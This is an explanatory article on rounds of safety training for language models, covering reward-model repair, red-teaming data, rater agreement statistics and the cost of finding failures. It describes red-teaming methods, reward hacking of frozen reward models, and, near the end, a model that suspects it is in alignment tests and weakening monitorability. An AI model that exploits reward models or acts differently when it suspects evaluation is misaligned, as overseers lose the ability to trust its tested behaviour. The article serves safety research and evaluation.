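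This work also concerned general quality rather than harm. The repaired model was 85.1% accurate on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 85.4% for a model trained the ordinary way. Correcting strange errors in general quality apparently did not improve the model's judgement of harm.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, applied a similar idea to harm data from Anthropic's published comparisons and from BeaverTails, a safety dataset by the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF. To find harmful responses that score too well, they trained a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, the method takes the policy's most probable next tokens and favours the one with the highest reward. The result should be a harmful response that scores as though it were harmless.

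The same procedure also finds good responses that score too low. A well-behaved policy writes the response while the method favours tokens with low reward. Simpler methods, such as random changes to the text, also found bad responses with high scores, but they largely failed to find good ones with low scores.

The researchers made such variants for 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model on the ones it had scored wrongly. On average, the retrained model handled padded, repeated, capitalised or misspelled text better, and it remained about as accurate on ordinary test pairs. No person labelled the new examples, so the method depends on the reversed policy's responses being bad and the well-behaved policy's being good. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that another round of human labelling could improve these examples. The prompts came from the existing datasets, so the method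 searches a wider range of responses but doesn't cover new requests.

A team can also leave the faulty reward model unchanged and add a detector. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one policy looks for ways to exploit a frozen reward model while an "auditor" learns to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During later training, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. Any exploit the auditor misses can still become more common.

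Liang and colleagues search over both prompts and responses for errors in the reward model. Their attacker model builds each new request from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. Using the errors they found to repair the reward model raised its accuracy on a difficult set of dangerous requests in RewardBench from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its accuracy on harmless questions that look dangerous fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%.

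The repaired policy gave safe answers to 95% of HarmBench prompts when the attacker shifted towards combinations of topics and tactics that had already exposed failures, and to 88% when it sampled combinations evenly. But the attacker could only draw topics and tactics from a list the researchers had written, so it could easily have missed a kind of harm that wasn't on the list.

### What a round needs to label

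Red-teamers and policy training both tend to miss safe responses that the harm model scores as harmful. Red-teamers are trying to elicit harmful responses, so they have little reason to report an acceptable one with a bad score. Policy training makes such responses rarer, and the team sees only more refusals. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for being oversensitive to trigger words, which can cause these errors. To find these errors, a team has to collect good answers to harmless questions that look dangerous, then check their scores.

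A round therefore needs data from several sources:

| Data to label | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The latest policy's responses to old prompts | Harmful responses that training has begun to favour |
| Responses to new red-team prompts | Harmful responses to requests missing from earlier data |
| Good answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous | Safe responses that score as harmful |
| Ordinary helpfulness comparisons | Poor ranking of responses that are all safe |

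For old prompts, the most useful responses to label are those that score well on both helpfulness and safety. In the invented example, 1,000 random responses from the original policy include 45 harmful ones that the harm model passes, while 1,000 responses selected for high scores on both include about 130. A team should also label some random responses, because it can't estimate the overall rate of harm from the selected ones alone.

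New red-team prompts can be a fairly small part of the total. They made up about 9% of Safe RLHF's prompts in round two and 11% in round three. Safe RLHF did not compare different amounts, so these figures don't show that 10% is the right share. Bukharin and colleagues found that more adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which suggests that variety matters more than number.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out an entire type of training data. Without general helpfulness data, false refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 14%, and accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 51%. Leaving out harmless prompts that look dangerous almost doubled false refusals but raised the share of safe answers on StrongReject from 97% to 99%, so a team that measured only safety would have chosen that mixture.

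## Do people agree less on harm labels in later rounds?

Every round depends on people's labels, and people don't always agree about what is harmful. In an early round, raters might typically compare a refusal with a full answer to a request for help with a violent crime, and few would disagree about which is more harmful. Once training has removed most of the full answers, raters have to judge vague advice, half-refusals and doubtful jokes. One would therefore expect them to disagree more in each round, so that each new harm model learns from less reliable labels.

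The published evidence is mixed. Agreement fell sharply between two rounds of a hate-speech project, but Meta's raters agreed more about models that rarely broke its safety rules. Part of the conflict arises because two common measures of agreement can move in opposite directions on the same labels.

### How a measure can rise while another falls

Suppose two raters label 1,000 responses from an early policy and 1,000 from a late one:

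| | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 450 | 20 |
| Both raters say safe | 450 | 930 |
| Only the first rater says harmful | 50 | 25 |
| Only the second rater says harmful | 50 | 25 |
| **Raw agreement** | 90% | 95% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **Share of flagged responses that both flagged** | 82% | 29% |

Raw agreement is the share of responses that get the same label from both raters. Raters who guess will also agree sometimes, so kappa and AC1 both correct for chance:

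$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the raw agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The two measures calculate chance agreement, *p_e*, differently. Cohen's kappa uses the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at that rater's usual rates. In the late round each rater calls 4.5% of responses harmful, so random labels would match 0.045² + 0.955² = 91.4% of the time. The actual agreement of 95% is only modestly higher. Gwet's AC1 sets *p_e* to 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of harmful labels. This gives 8.6% in the late round, so the correction for chance is small.

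Both measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. AC1 mostly reflects how often raters agree about a typical response, which late in training is clearly safe. Kappa depends much more on whether raters flag the same responses as harmful. The last row of the table shows this most directly, with at least one rater flagging 70 of the late responses and both flagging only 20. That row matters most to a team looking for its policy's remaining failures.

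Kappa can also fall when the raters are just as accurate and the responses are no harder to label. Suppose two raters each mislabel 5.3% of responses at random. They will agree about 90% of the time, whatever the mix of responses. If half of the responses are truly harmful, kappa is 0.80, but if only 2% are, it is 0.24. In the second case, each rater wrongly labels more responses as harmful than there are harmful responses.

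The studies below also use Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and can handle missing ratings and scales with several levels. On the labels in the table, both measures give almost the same values as Cohen's kappa, so they also tend to fall when one label becomes rare.

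### Agreement in the red-teaming projects

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge the success of 1,000 attacks, half of them on Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter prompted model and half on the RLHF model of the same size. The red-teamer's own rating made four per attack, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Ratings compared | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|
| Red-teamer and reviewers, full scale | 0.32 |
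| Red-teamer and reviewers, with 3 and 4 counted as success | 0.49 |
| Reviewers only, with 3 and 4 counted as success | 0.55 |

Agreement rose when the ratings had only two categories, so some of the disagreement was about the degree of harm. It rose again when the red-teamers' ratings were excluded, as they may have judged their attacks by what they had intended. The researchers still describe the agreement as "poor to fair".

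The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on each red-teamer's judgement. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers carried out 80% of the attacks, so the harmlessness preference model learned largely what those 50 people considered harmful.

Comparing the two models in this sample could have tested the hypothesis, since only one was trained with reinforcement learning against harm scores. But the paper pools them, so it doesn't show whether reviewers agreed less about the safer model.

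In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65%. All three are raw percentages for responses from the first round, so they can't show whether agreement changed in later rounds.

The project's quality control could also have hidden one. The team kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, all of whom had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time in a test. Researchers then checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels they checked. If later responses were harder to judge, the result might have been more rejected batches rather than lower agreement in the final data. (Two workers who each match the researchers on 90% of two-way choices must match each other on at least 80%. The 66.53% therefore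 probably describes labels before this review, or a stricter test.)

The main evidence against a decline in agreement comes from *Llama 2*. In Meta's final safety evaluation, agreement among the three raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the batch. Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 and AC2; AC2 gives partial credit when raters choose nearby points on a scale. Agreement was lower for models that often violated the guidelines, such as Vicuna, and higher for models that rarely did, such as ChatGPT, Falcon and Llama 2. For Llama 2, it averaged 0.92.

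The invented example shows how this can happen even if raters struggle with the harmful responses. When 4.5% of labels are "harmful", an AC1 of 0.92 is compatible with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.15, which would mean that both raters flagged just 10% of the responses that at least one of them flagged. Meta's raters may have done much better, and AC2 scores can't be converted so simply. But the top three points on Meta's five-point scale all meant "no violation" and differed in helpfulness and other qualities, so some of the measured agreement was not about harm. Meta's figures are good evidence that raters seldom disagree about a safe model's output, but only weak evidence that they would pick out the same failures.

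The same caution applies to *SALSA* (2026), which tested an automated attack and also measured agreement with AC2. Its four annotators agreed least, at 0.64, about how harmful the responses to an older baseline attack were. *SALSA* attributes this to responses that engaged only partly with the requests, since people can reasonably disagree about how bad a partial answer is. This supports the hypothesis, because policies partway through safety training also give mixed answers, such as an objection followed by harmful content. However, ratings for the paper's own attack clustered near the top of the scale, which would tend to raise AC2 for that attack anyway.

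### A fall in agreement between two rounds

The closest thing to a round-by-round measurement comes from hate-speech detection. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier, then spent four rounds asking trained annotators to write posts that would fool it and retraining it on the results. Other annotators checked the labels. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.815 in round two to 0.55 in round three.

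The researchers suggest that agreement fell because the content became subtler. "Animosity", their category for implicit abuse, grew from 15% to 24% of the hateful posts, and people tend to disagree about it more. The fall did not come from one label becoming rare, since hateful posts made up half of the data in both rounds.

The additional animosity probably explains only part of the drop in agreement. If alpha describes the choice between "hate" and "not hate", a value of 0.815 means that two annotators disagree about roughly 9% of posts, and 0.55 means roughly 22%. The additional animosity made up less than 5% of all posts. Even if annotators had disagreed about every one of those posts, this would explain only about a third of the increase in disagreement.

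Two other changes probably removed easy cases. In round three, annotators based their posts on real hateful content from the internet. The researchers had also banned the simple templates that some annotators used in round two, such as a group's name followed by an insult. The guidelines also changed after each round, but the added detail should have raised agreement, if anything.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but Vidgen and colleagues asked people to write difficult posts, whereas a safety-trained policy in red-teaming rounds produces many plain refusals that are easy to label. The comparison fits best for the failures that remain once those refusals are set aside.

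Choosing difficult cases can have a similar effect within a single round. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected labels for borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced four levels of harm to two, and most disagreements on the original scale were between neighbouring levels. Despite this moderate agreement, the combined labels were still useful. Training a classifier on them instead of the dataset's original labels for the same prompts raised its average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 balances missed harm against false alarms.)

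### Four models judged by the same panel

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 17 annotators rate four models' responses to the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of which included images. The models were not successive versions of one policy, but the fixed prompts and shared panel make it easier to see whether agreement depends on how often a model causes harm:

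| Model | Harmful responses | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 |

Agreement on harm labels does not consistently rise or fall as harm becomes rarer. It rises from Pixtral to GPT-4o, then drops steeply for Claude, the safest model.

The researchers attribute Claude's low figure to its many refusals. More than half of the disagreements about its responses were over whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which is not a disagreement about harm. This explains the low figure only if the researchers treated refusals as a separate level when they calculated alpha. If they used the annotators' five-point scale, on which both kinds of response count as "not at all harmful", the more likely cause is that higher ratings were rare. With Pixtral, annotators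 often disagreed at the severe end of the scale about how much harm a response could do.

A follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), came closer to comparing versions over time by using the same prompts on a newer model from each of the four developers. The share of harmful responses rose for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and fell for Mistral's and Alibaba's. But the panel shrank from 17 raters to 12, so a change in agreement between the two phases could come from the raters instead of the models.

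Raters can differ a good deal in strictness. In the statistical model that Ford and colleagues fitted to all 82,256 ratings, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 1.8 times the average rater's odds of calling a response harmful. The fitting procedure did not fully converge, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### Comparisons turn into near-ties

Harm models also learn from comparisons, and these can become less reliable even when everyone agrees about which responses are safe. *Llama 2* reports how often the safety reward model agreed with annotators on Meta's safety comparisons, grouped by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response:

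| Annotator's preference | Agreement of the safety reward model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% |
| Better | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% |

The model did little better than chance on near-ties. The paper reports that annotators also agreed with each other more when the responses were clearly different, but it gives no figures.

Over Meta's 14 weekly batches, the share of near-ties increased "dramatically" while the share of strong preferences fell. Meta attributes this to improvements in the chat model, which meant annotators more often had to choose between two equally good responses. The trend affected a large part of the training data because the batches also grew, and the last three contained 45% of all comparisons.

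However, it combines safety and helpfulness comparisons, so near-ties may have grown faster in one than in the other. Meta also added annotators over time and asked for more complex prompts, and either change could have affected how often people felt unsure.

Raters can find two responses nearly tied without having any doubt about harm. Two raters may agree that both responses are good refusals and still choose differently because one prefers a warmer tone. A harm model trained on that choice learns to treat a slight preference about tone as a difference in safety. Letting raters declare a tie would avoid this. So would collecting a separate safety label for each response, as both Meta and Dai and colleagues did.

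Safe RLHF gives some indirect evidence that its later comparisons remained meaningful. Its third-round cost model still ranked about 74% of test pairs correctly. No model can beat chance on pairs that split workers evenly, so if each test label came from one worker, two workers judging independently must agree at least 0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 62% of the time. Agreement could still have declined somewhat, but the third-round rankings in the test set can't have been close to random.

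### Automatic judges split over the successful attacks

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a pattern among automatic judges like the one in the invented late round. They used eight evaluators from published red-teaming work to judge 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an attack that seldom worked. The evaluators were three safety classifiers, a search for refusal phrases, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every response using a written criterion and counted 48 successful attacks.

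All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), labeling 918 as failures and 10 as successes. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks (81%) that the human labels counted as successful.

The researchers also tried a second attack, which worked on most requests. For one of the models, two evaluators put the attack's success rate at 66% and 97%, so they disagreed about at least 31% of the responses. Overall, evaluators disagreed more often when most attacks succeeded, but when few succeeded, the disagreements were mainly about the responses that a safety team most needs to label correctly.

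The choice of classifier can change which model looks safer. Under the first attack, the older Llama model looked more vulnerable than the newer one according to one classifier (4.4% against 1.9%) and less vulnerable according to another (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models. A team that relied on one judge to compare two successive policies could be misled in the same way.

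Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to evaluators that apply different criteria, some that make errors such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb, and others that use different cutoffs to turn a score into a verdict. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only 5s, as Guo and colleagues did when testing MTSA, gave 1.3%.

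These evaluators are programs, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people would disagree. Because one person provided all the human labels, the study can't measure agreement between people. Its kappa values, from 0.21 to 0.81, measure each evaluator's agreement with that person.

### The missing test with fixed raters

No published work measures agreement in every round with the same raters. Meta added annotators over time, Vidgen and colleagues revised their guidelines, and Ford and colleagues changed their panel. Ganguli and colleagues pooled their two models, and Dai and colleagues report agreement for only one round.

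In a better test, the same raters would label a mix of responses from all the rounds under one set of guidelines, without knowing which policy wrote each response. The researchers could then compare agreement by round. They should report the full table of labels as well as a single agreement coefficient, to help readers tell whether any drop in agreement came from responses being harder to judge or from harm being rarer. Other researchers could still run this test on Safe RLHF's released data with new raters.

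The evidence so far suggests that people agree less in later rounds, but only for some judgments. As a policy improves, they probably agree less about responses that at least one of them flags, and about which of two safe responses is better. They probably agree more about a randomly chosen response, because most responses are clearly safe.

### What majority voting does to the cost model

Teams often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, as Meta did in its final safety evaluation. The effect of training a cost model on majority labels depends on why the raters disagreed.

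Careful raters who share a definition of harm can still disagree about ambiguous responses, such as one that declines to help with a burglary but describes in general terms how burglars choose houses. Suppose two of three raters call it harmful. If the cost model trains on all three labels, the sign term in Safe RLHF's loss is smallest where σ(*C*) = 2/3, which gives a cost of 0.69, not far above zero. If it trains only on the majority label, the sign term keeps pushing the cost up, as it would if all three raters had called the response harmful. Keeping the individual labels preserves the information that the case was borderline.

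Raters may also lack the expertise to judge a response. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers asked the model how to make weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a working answer from a useless one. Wan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with their labels. An annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would run, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible.

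Voting helps only if raters are right more often than not. If three independent raters each have an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time. If a misleading response lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. The cost model then learns the shared mistake from labels that look reliable because the raters mostly agree. A team can correct this only by asking someone who knows the subject.

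A well-chosen definition of harm sometimes reduces the expertise annotators need. Wan and colleagues count a response that supplies steps towards making a weapon as harmful even if the steps would not work, so annotators don't have to know whether they would.

Definitions of harm are a third source of disagreement. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. In one of their examples, a model that was asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story as violent, while another classifier and one version of the GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. People can also disagree about whether a story like this is violent or a parody.

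Annotators can also have different thresholds for harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes an audit of 1,050 responses in which one annotator marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. Even if the first annotator had also marked all 103 of those, their kappa would have been at most 0.75.

When workers define harm differently, a majority vote applies whichever definition is most common on the panel. Suppose 60% of a company's workers consider absurd stories like the pirate one harmless. A random panel of three will label such a story harmless 65% of the time and harmful the other 35%. The cost model then receives contradictory labels for nearly identical responses, and the sign term settles at a cost of about −0.6. If the company hires stricter workers before the next round, the cost of these stories can rise above zero even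 though neither the policy nor the written rules have changed.

Discussion before labelling can settle what "harmful" should cover, but collecting more votes can't. For *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, three of the researchers first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chose examples. They then labelled 1,000 responses independently and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95. A commercial labelling project should expect lower agreement, because a large crowd of annotators wouldn't have written the rules together.

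## What each further failure costs to find

As a policy becomes safer, red-teamers need more time to find each new failure, and annotators read more safe responses for every harmful one. *Llama 2* reports the only published figures that measure this in hours of work over one model's successive rounds of training. For the 7-billion-parameter version, red-teamers at first found an average of 1.8 prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response, and 0.45 after several exercises. Finding one failure therefore took about 33 minutes of work at the start and about 133 at the end.

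The paper doesn't give the number of exercises or any rates between the first and last, so the effort needed to find a failure may have risen steadily or jumped after a particular exercise. It describes the red-teamers as experts but doesn't report how good they were at attacking models, whether the same people took part throughout, or whether they knew about earlier finds. Red-teamers told to avoid old attacks would have had a harder task with each exercise, even against an unchanged model.

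The total hours are missing too. If each exercise had taken 20 person-hours, the red-teamers would have found 36 failures in the first and 9 in the last. With only 9 failures, the true final rate could, by chance, be between about 0.2 and 0.85 failures per hour. The time needed to find each failure would still have risen, by a factor of about two to nine.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has measured something related in newer models. According to a government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, finding further failures may take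 almost no effort, so this figure measures the time to find the first jailbreak, not each failure. AISI could still bypass every system it tested.

### A price per success

Ganguli and colleagues report what they paid red-teamers, which allows a rough estimate of the cost per successful attack. Most of Anthropic's red-teamers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They reported success in about 35% of attacks, so each success cost about $4.30 to $5.40 in pay. At the same rates, all 38,961 attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000.

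Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which implies at least 3.5 reported successes per hour, about twice the rate at which Meta's red-teamers started. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the models differed and Anthropic's workers judged their own success. About 70% of their attacks were on plain or prompted models, which had little or no safety training. A success against the safest models must have cost more, but the paper doesn't give the success rates needed to calculate how much.

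The estimate leaves out platform fees and the cost of the staff who designed the task and the reviewers who later checked a sample of the attacks. It also leaves out the higher pay of the 17 workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who earned $20 an hour. Specialists would cost even more. At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, each failure Meta found would have cost $33 at first and $133 at the end.

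Some of the successful attacks were also similar to one another. Most workers earned a fixed amount per set, which gave them a reason to work fast, and some filled in a template that asked for one insulting term after another. A team learns about as much from one such success as from fifty. To find the cost of each new weakness, it would have to group similar attacks and divide the total cost by the number of groups.

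### Finding, labelling and retraining

The $4 to $5 covered harm labels as well as the search, since red-teamers picked the more harmful of two responses at every turn. Anthropic's main set of about 42,000 harm comparisons came from attacks on a prompted model. If these were the 17,739 attacks on the largest such model, each attack produced about 2.4 comparisons, at 60 to 80 cents per comparison. Showing two responses also gave red-teamers two chances per message to see a failure, which Ganguli and colleagues think doubled the speed of the search.

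Counting the resources for finding failures, labelling responses and retraining separately is still useful, because they change differently from round to round. Finding a failure takes more effort as the policy improves. Labelling one response takes about the same effort in each round, unless the responses become longer or harder to judge. Retraining takes about the same resources in every round, however many failures the red-teamers found.

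Suppose that retraining the models and rerunning the safety tests after a round of red-teaming costs $20,000. That adds $20 to the cost of each new failure if the round found 1,000, or $200 if it found 100. A team can save money by waiting until more failures have accumulated, but meanwhile the policy keeps its known weaknesses and red-teamers waste time finding them again.

Published costs for retraining a harm model are scarce. One outside estimate suggests that human data can cost more than computation, at least across the industry. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by ddkang, compares the 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies with the cost of the computation used to train leading models that year, and finds the revenue about 3.1 times higher. This ratio is a poor guide to any one safety project because the revenue covers every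 kind of labelling and every customer, while the computation covers only some models.

Time can also be the scarcest resource. Meta delayed the release of its 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model because it had not had enough time for red-teaming.

### How many responses to label

A team can also look for failures without red-teamers, by sampling responses to a set of prompts and labelling them all. The number of labels it needs is the number of harmful responses it wants divided by the share of responses that are harmful. The wages in the table assume that each response takes one minute to label, which is an invented figure, and that annotators earn $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, the range Dai and colleagues give for Safe RLHF's annotators.

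| Share of responses that are harmful | Labels needed to find 1,000 harmful ones | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.08% (Alpaca-7B) | 1,900 | 31 | $220–$290 |
| 2.45% (Beaver-v3) | 41,000 | 680 | $4,800–$6,200 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 16,700 | $117,000–$152,000 |

Three rounds of Safe RLHF would have made each harmful response about 22 times as expensive to find this way. A few thousand dollars is still not much for a company that trains language models. The cost becomes serious when harmful responses are much rarer than they were for Beaver-v3, or when specialists have to label the responses.

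Annotators' mistakes add to the work. If they wrongly flag 3% of safe responses, the search at 2.45% yields about 1,200 false alarms along with the 1,000 harmful responses. A second reading of everything flagged would remove most of the false alarms for little extra money. Finding the harmful responses that annotators had marked as safe would require paying for a second reading of all 41,000.

In Safe RLHF, the labelling needed to find each failure rose more slowly than it would have with random sampling, because the team kept unsolved prompts in the mix and added new attacks. The share of labelled pairs containing at least one harmful response fell from 59% in round one to 17% in round three, so the labelling per such pair increased by a factor of about 3.5. This excludes the time researchers spent devising attacks, which the paper does not report.

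### What it takes to show that failures are rare

A team that has labelled many responses and found no harmful ones may want to know how high the true rate could still be. If the rate is *p* and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures among *n* responses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

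To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of responses are harmful, a team needs about 3,000 labelled responses with no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of responses needed is about 3 divided by the target rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the team finds one failure, it needs about 4,700 responses in all to reach the same bound.

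This test takes far fewer responses than finding 1,000 failures, but it is hard to pass. A policy whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of producing 3,000 responses without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its true rate must be about one in 13,000.

Comparing two versions takes far more labels. Suppose one round halves the rate of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. The team needs about 23,500 labelled responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Meta's final safety evaluation of Llama 2 used about 2,000 prompts with three raters each, which was enough to measure a violation rate of 4%. Even if it had found no violations, the true rate could have been as high as 0.15%, and the evaluation could not have detected a drop from 0.2% to 0.1%.

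The rule also applies to hours of red-teaming. A team that finds nothing in 100 person-hours can say with 95% confidence that similar testers would average fewer than 0.03 failures per hour, or about one every 33 hours. This assumes that failures turn up at a steady rate, which is doubtful if the red-teamers run out of ideas.

Either bound applies only to the kind of prompt or tester that produced it. Sampling the same 300 prompts ten times each gives 3,000 responses but reveals little about requests outside those 300. An automatic judge can also miss harmful responses. MART's safety reward model missed at least two in five of those from the final policy. If a judge misses two in five and flags none of 3,000 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%.

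### Annotation volumes and pay

Meta's weekly batches, which combined safety and helpfulness comparisons, grew 45-fold over the project:

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 799 |

Meta attributes the growth to adding annotators and to their working faster as they got used to the task. But each comparison also required more reading. The average length of an example, which consists of the conversation so far and one response, almost doubled, partly because Meta asked for more conversations with several turns.

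Meta did not disclose what it paid. When the model came out, Lambert estimated the amount from market rates in his newsletter post *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM*. The post was corrected inconsistently, and its figures range from about $8 million to $25 million. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats the $8 million figure but cites the same post, so it is not independent support. The range works out to between $5.60 and $17.60 per comparison. That is many times what Anthropic's crowdworkers earned per comparison, although a vendor's price also includes management and profit, and Meta's conversations were probably longer.

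The share of the bill spent on safety is unknown. Safety data made up about a tenth of the examples in Meta's test of different amounts of safety data, but its share of the comparisons may have been different.

Smaller projects pay less in total but may waste a larger share of what they spend. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. At the prices estimated for Llama 2, $500,000 would buy 28,000 to 89,000 comparisons. Safe RLHF used 30,500 to 33,300 pairs in each round.

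Safe RLHF's annotators worked eight hours each weekday and earned about two to two and a half times the local average hourly wage. Judging several responses per prompt made each pair cheaper, since six responses need only six safety labels but yield 15 pairs. Those pairs are less informative than 15 separate ones because they reuse the same six responses.

The researchers checked at least 10% of each batch, which added to the cost. For the 41,000 responses in the earlier example, this would mean at least 4,100 checks by people whose time costs much more than an annotator's. Dai and colleagues list "substantial" financial costs among the limitations of their work. They used cost and reward models for quick evaluations because human evaluation took too much time and money.

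### Cheaper attacks, labels and searches

Attacker models reduce the human time each attempt takes, but not necessarily the number of attempts needed to find a failure. In *MART*, the attacker needed about three prompts per failure in the first round and ten in the fourth. This increase matters less than it would with human attackers, because a model can write thousands of prompts in the time a person takes to write a few. In *SEAS*, a classifier labelled 125,000 answers per round, which would have taken people about 2,100 hours at a minute per answer.

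A developer can write down its labeling rules and have a model apply them. *Constitutional AI* produced 182,831 harm comparisons this way, without any human harm labels. The same number of human labels would have cost around $120,000 to $150,000 at the price per comparison of Anthropic's earlier red-teaming, or $1 million to $3.2 million at the prices estimated for Llama 2. The saving is large in either case, even after paying for computation and for people to write and revise the rules.

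People still need to check the labels, and they need to check more of them as failures become rarer. In *ARES*, people checked the automatic judge's labels on 100 answers. Even if the judge had correctly labelled all 100 "safe", its error rate on such labels could be as high as 3% by the rule of three. If 2.45% of a policy's answers were harmful, a judge that labelled every answer "safe" would be wrong only 2.45% of the time. Checking a judge on a very safe policy therefore takes thousands of human labels, or a sample chosen to contain more of the difficult cases.

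The other way to save money is to choose which responses people label. Suppose 2.45% of responses are harmful, and the 5% with the worst harm scores include four-fifths of the harmful ones. Annotators who read only that 5% find one harmful response for every 2.6 labels, instead of one for every 41. The policy has to generate more responses, but that costs much less than paying people to read them.

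The harm model saves labels mostly on failures it can already recognise. The remaining fifth of the harmful responses are in the other 95%, where annotators need about 194 labels to find each one. These failures would be the most useful for retraining the harm model, but finding one takes about 75 times as many labels as finding one the model scores correctly.

Disagreement between judges is a better guide to such cases. Wan and colleagues' eight judges disagreed on 112 of 1,040 responses, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that a person counted as successful. A team that sent only the disputed responses to an annotator would have needed 2.9 labels per successful attack, compared with 21.7 for labelling everything. It would have missed attacks on which all the judges made the same mistake, and would still have to label a random sample of responses to estimate how many there are.

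### When a falling discovery rate is misleading

Red-teamers may find fewer failures per hour because the policy has improved, or because they are tired and reusing ideas that have stopped working. At Anthropic, about 50 workers carried out 80% of the attacks, so if those workers had run out of ideas, the overall success rate would have dropped even against an unchanged policy. The hourly rate also falls if attacks take longer. A ten-turn conversation may expose a worse failure than a single question does, but a red-teamer can try far fewer of them in an hour.

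Testing old and new versions side by side would separate most of these causes. Red-teamers would attack both in the same weeks without knowing which was which, much as Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random. Meta reports no such comparison, but suppose its final red-teamers had found only 0.9 failures per hour on the original model, where the first ones had found 1.8. Training could not explain that drop, so the model would have become only twice as hard to attack, not four times.

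Even this test can mislead if the newer version is better at recognising tests. In one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected.

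A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found evidence linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

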